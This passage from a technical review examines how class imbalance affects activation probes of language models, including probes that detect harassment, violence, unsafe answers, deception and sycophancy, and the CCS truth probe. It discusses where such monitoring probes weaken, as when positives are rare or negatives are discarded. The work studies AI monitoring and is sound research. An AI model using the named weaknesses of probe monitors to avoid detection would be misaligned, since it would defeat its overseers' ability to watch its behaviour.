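Recall at a 10% false-positive rate changed in the same direction as AUC in all four cases. Weighting therefore had a small effect on the model that supplied the training data and made the probe worse on other models.

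The small effect on the same model fits the theory of separable data. With 600 training examples and 600 reference angles, some hyperplane almost certainly separates the classes, and in that case class weights can change the direction only through the penalty. Balancing the weights also weakens the penalty relative to the loss, about fivefold when the penalty is strong and 5% of examples are positive. If the penalty setting stayed the same, the experiment tested the combined effect of balancing the classes and weakening the penalty.

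The experiment has limited relevance to concept directions in activation space. The reference angles aren't linear functions of the activation, so the probe's weights don't define a single direction there. Bakker and Louizos also reported AUC rather than the angle between the weighted and unweighted fits.

#### Attention probes

Class weighting helped attention probes much more than linear probes. On the reference angles, unweighted attention probes did considerably worse than linear probes, and balancing the weights narrowed the gap. Bakker and Louizos suggest that when positives are rare, learning which tokens matter does little to reduce the probe's training loss. Tyagi and Heimersheim's attention probes similarly had a lower AUC with many extra negatives, but often achieved high recall after balanced training.

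Imbalance can harm an attention probe in a way that it can't harm a linear probe on averaged tokens, because the attention probe has to learn which tokens to combine as well as a direction. However, weighting doesn't always help a model that learns nonlinear features. Bakker and Louizos found that balancing improved neither AUC nor recall for a neural network with one hidden layer.

### How probing papers handle imbalance

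Many researchers balance their training data without testing whether balancing helps. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained probes on GPT-4o to detect harassment and violence in 2,610 hand-labelled passages. They always balanced the training set and left the test set imbalanced, with 149 positives and 373 negatives for harassment.

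If the training passages had the same mix, they included about 596 positives and 1,492 negatives, so balancing discarded about 900 negatives. If the two classes had equal variances, this would increase the squared error of a mean-difference estimate by 43%. With 596 positives, the increase would be small in absolute terms.

Discarding negatives matters more in their tests with fewer positives. A balanced training set with ten positives has only ten negatives, though well over a thousand are available. The mean-difference calculation suggests that using all of them would improve the estimate about as much as moving to a balanced set with twenty positives. Experiments designed this way can therefore overstate how many positives a probe needs when negatives are plentiful.

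Other researchers have dealt with imbalance when choosing prompts. Bakker and Louizos had Qwen3-4B answer every prompt, then selected a set in which up to 40% of its answers were unsafe. Most of the models they later studied still gave few unsafe answers to those prompts.

Selecting prompts, unlike discarding negatives at random, can change the average negative, because the safe answers then include more responses to prompts that had led Qwen3-4B to misbehave. This may help if the probe has to distinguish safe from unsafe answers to dangerous requests.

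Bakker and Louizos compared weighted with unweighted probes. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared different numbers of negative examples and two ways of balancing the classes. Tillman and Mossing didn't compare balanced with unbalanced training. None of these papers compared all the options on the same data while tuning the penalty separately for each.

### An earlier test on sentence embeddings

Researchers were concerned about class ratios before they began probing large chat models. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2020) used probes to rank seven sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into one vector, by how well their vectors captured grammatical properties.

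Logistic regressions were trained for four two-class tasks on 10,000 to 30,000 examples, at class ratios of 1:1, 1:5 and 1:10. Seven encoders' scores at the unequal ratios were then correlated with their scores at 1:1. The correlation was typically 0.6 to 0.8 for the tasks involving swapped words and subject–verb agreement, and typically zero for those involving the number of the subject and the passive voice. Correlations were slightly lower at 1:10 than at 1:5.

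The zeros may exaggerate the disagreement. In their main analysis, Eger and colleagues set a correlation to zero if its p-value was above 0.2. With only seven encoders, that rule would set any correlation weaker than about 0.55 to zero. If they applied the same rule here, a reported zero could be a moderate positive correlation that seven data points were too few to establish.

The multilingual experiments used class ratios that were as uniform as possible, a sensible precaution when comparing encoders. However, a change in the ranking of encoders is weak evidence about concept directions, because the ranking can change while each encoder's direction stays the same, for example if their thresholds shift by different amounts.

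### Unsupervised truth probes

Imbalance can harm methods that search for a concept without labels even more. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a 2022 method, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". One of the two must be true. CCS then searches for a direction along which the statements in each pair have opposite values.

The statements in a pair also differ in their last word, "Yes" or "No", which has nothing to do with truth. To remove that difference, CCS subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" statements from the activation of each one, and does the same for the "No" statements. This works well if half of the correct answers are yes. But if 90% are yes, most of the "Yes" statements are true, so their average contains part of the truth direction, and subtracting it removes part of the signal.

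Suppose that truth moves an activation by the same amount in every pair, and let $q$ be the share of questions whose correct answer is yes. After the subtraction, the variance that truth causes between pairs is proportional to $q(1-q)$, the same factor that determined whether PCA could find a rare concept. This factor is 0.25 when the answers are balanced and 0.09 when 90% are yes, so the imbalance removes almost two-thirds of the variance. If every answer is yes, truth causes no variance between pairs.

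As the theory predicts, both the accuracy and the AUC of CCS fell on film reviews as the two answers became more unequal in number. The decline was somewhat smaller on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another. A researcher could avoid the problem by balancing the answers, but that requires knowing them, and CCS is supposed to work without labels.

Tillman and Mossing tested another unsupervised method, which finds the leading principal component of the differences between all pairs of training activations. Like ordinary PCA, it should perform poorly when positives are rare, but they balanced the training set, so they didn't test this. The balancing used labels, although the principal-component step didn't.

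### Measuring the angle itself

A limited search found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that fits the same estimator to activations at several class ratios and measures the angles between the resulting directions. None of the experiments above compares the steering effects of such directions.

Researchers measure angles between directions for other purposes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions from five types of probe for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares truth probes from different domains and finds that Mahalanobis cosine similarity predicts a probe's AUC on other data much better than ordinary cosine similarity does ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.56). Ying and colleagues also found it a much better predictor in their experiments. An experiment on class ratios should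 therefore report both similarities.

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) comes closest to a method for separating noise from a changed target. It splits a dataset's topics into two halves, estimates a direction from each, and measures how well the two directions agree. Across twenty such splits of English text, the agreement for one model's last-token activations was 0.86 for the mean difference and 0.52 for logistic regression. For Yoruba text, the values were 0.11 and −0.02, so the two directions were almost unrelated. The gap between the estimators might differ at other layers or with another penalty.

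The same approach could test the effect of class ratios. Suppose a researcher has thousands of positives for some concept and draws separate samples at two ratios, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_{aa}$ be the average cosine between directions from two samples at ratio $a$, $r_{bb}$ the same for ratio $b$, and $r_{ab}$ the average cosine between one direction from each ratio. If the samples are independent and the noise is spread over many dimensions, the cosine between the two average directions is approximately

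$$\frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{r_{aa}\,r_{bb}}}$$

For example, suppose $r_{aa}=0.64$ and $r_{bb}=0.81$, so the denominator is 0.72. If $r_{ab}$ is also 0.72, the ratio is 1, and noise explains all of the disagreement between the directions estimated at the two class ratios. If $r_{ab}$ is 0.54, the ratio is 0.75, and the average directions are 41 degrees apart. With large samples, that angle would mean the class ratio had changed the estimator's target.
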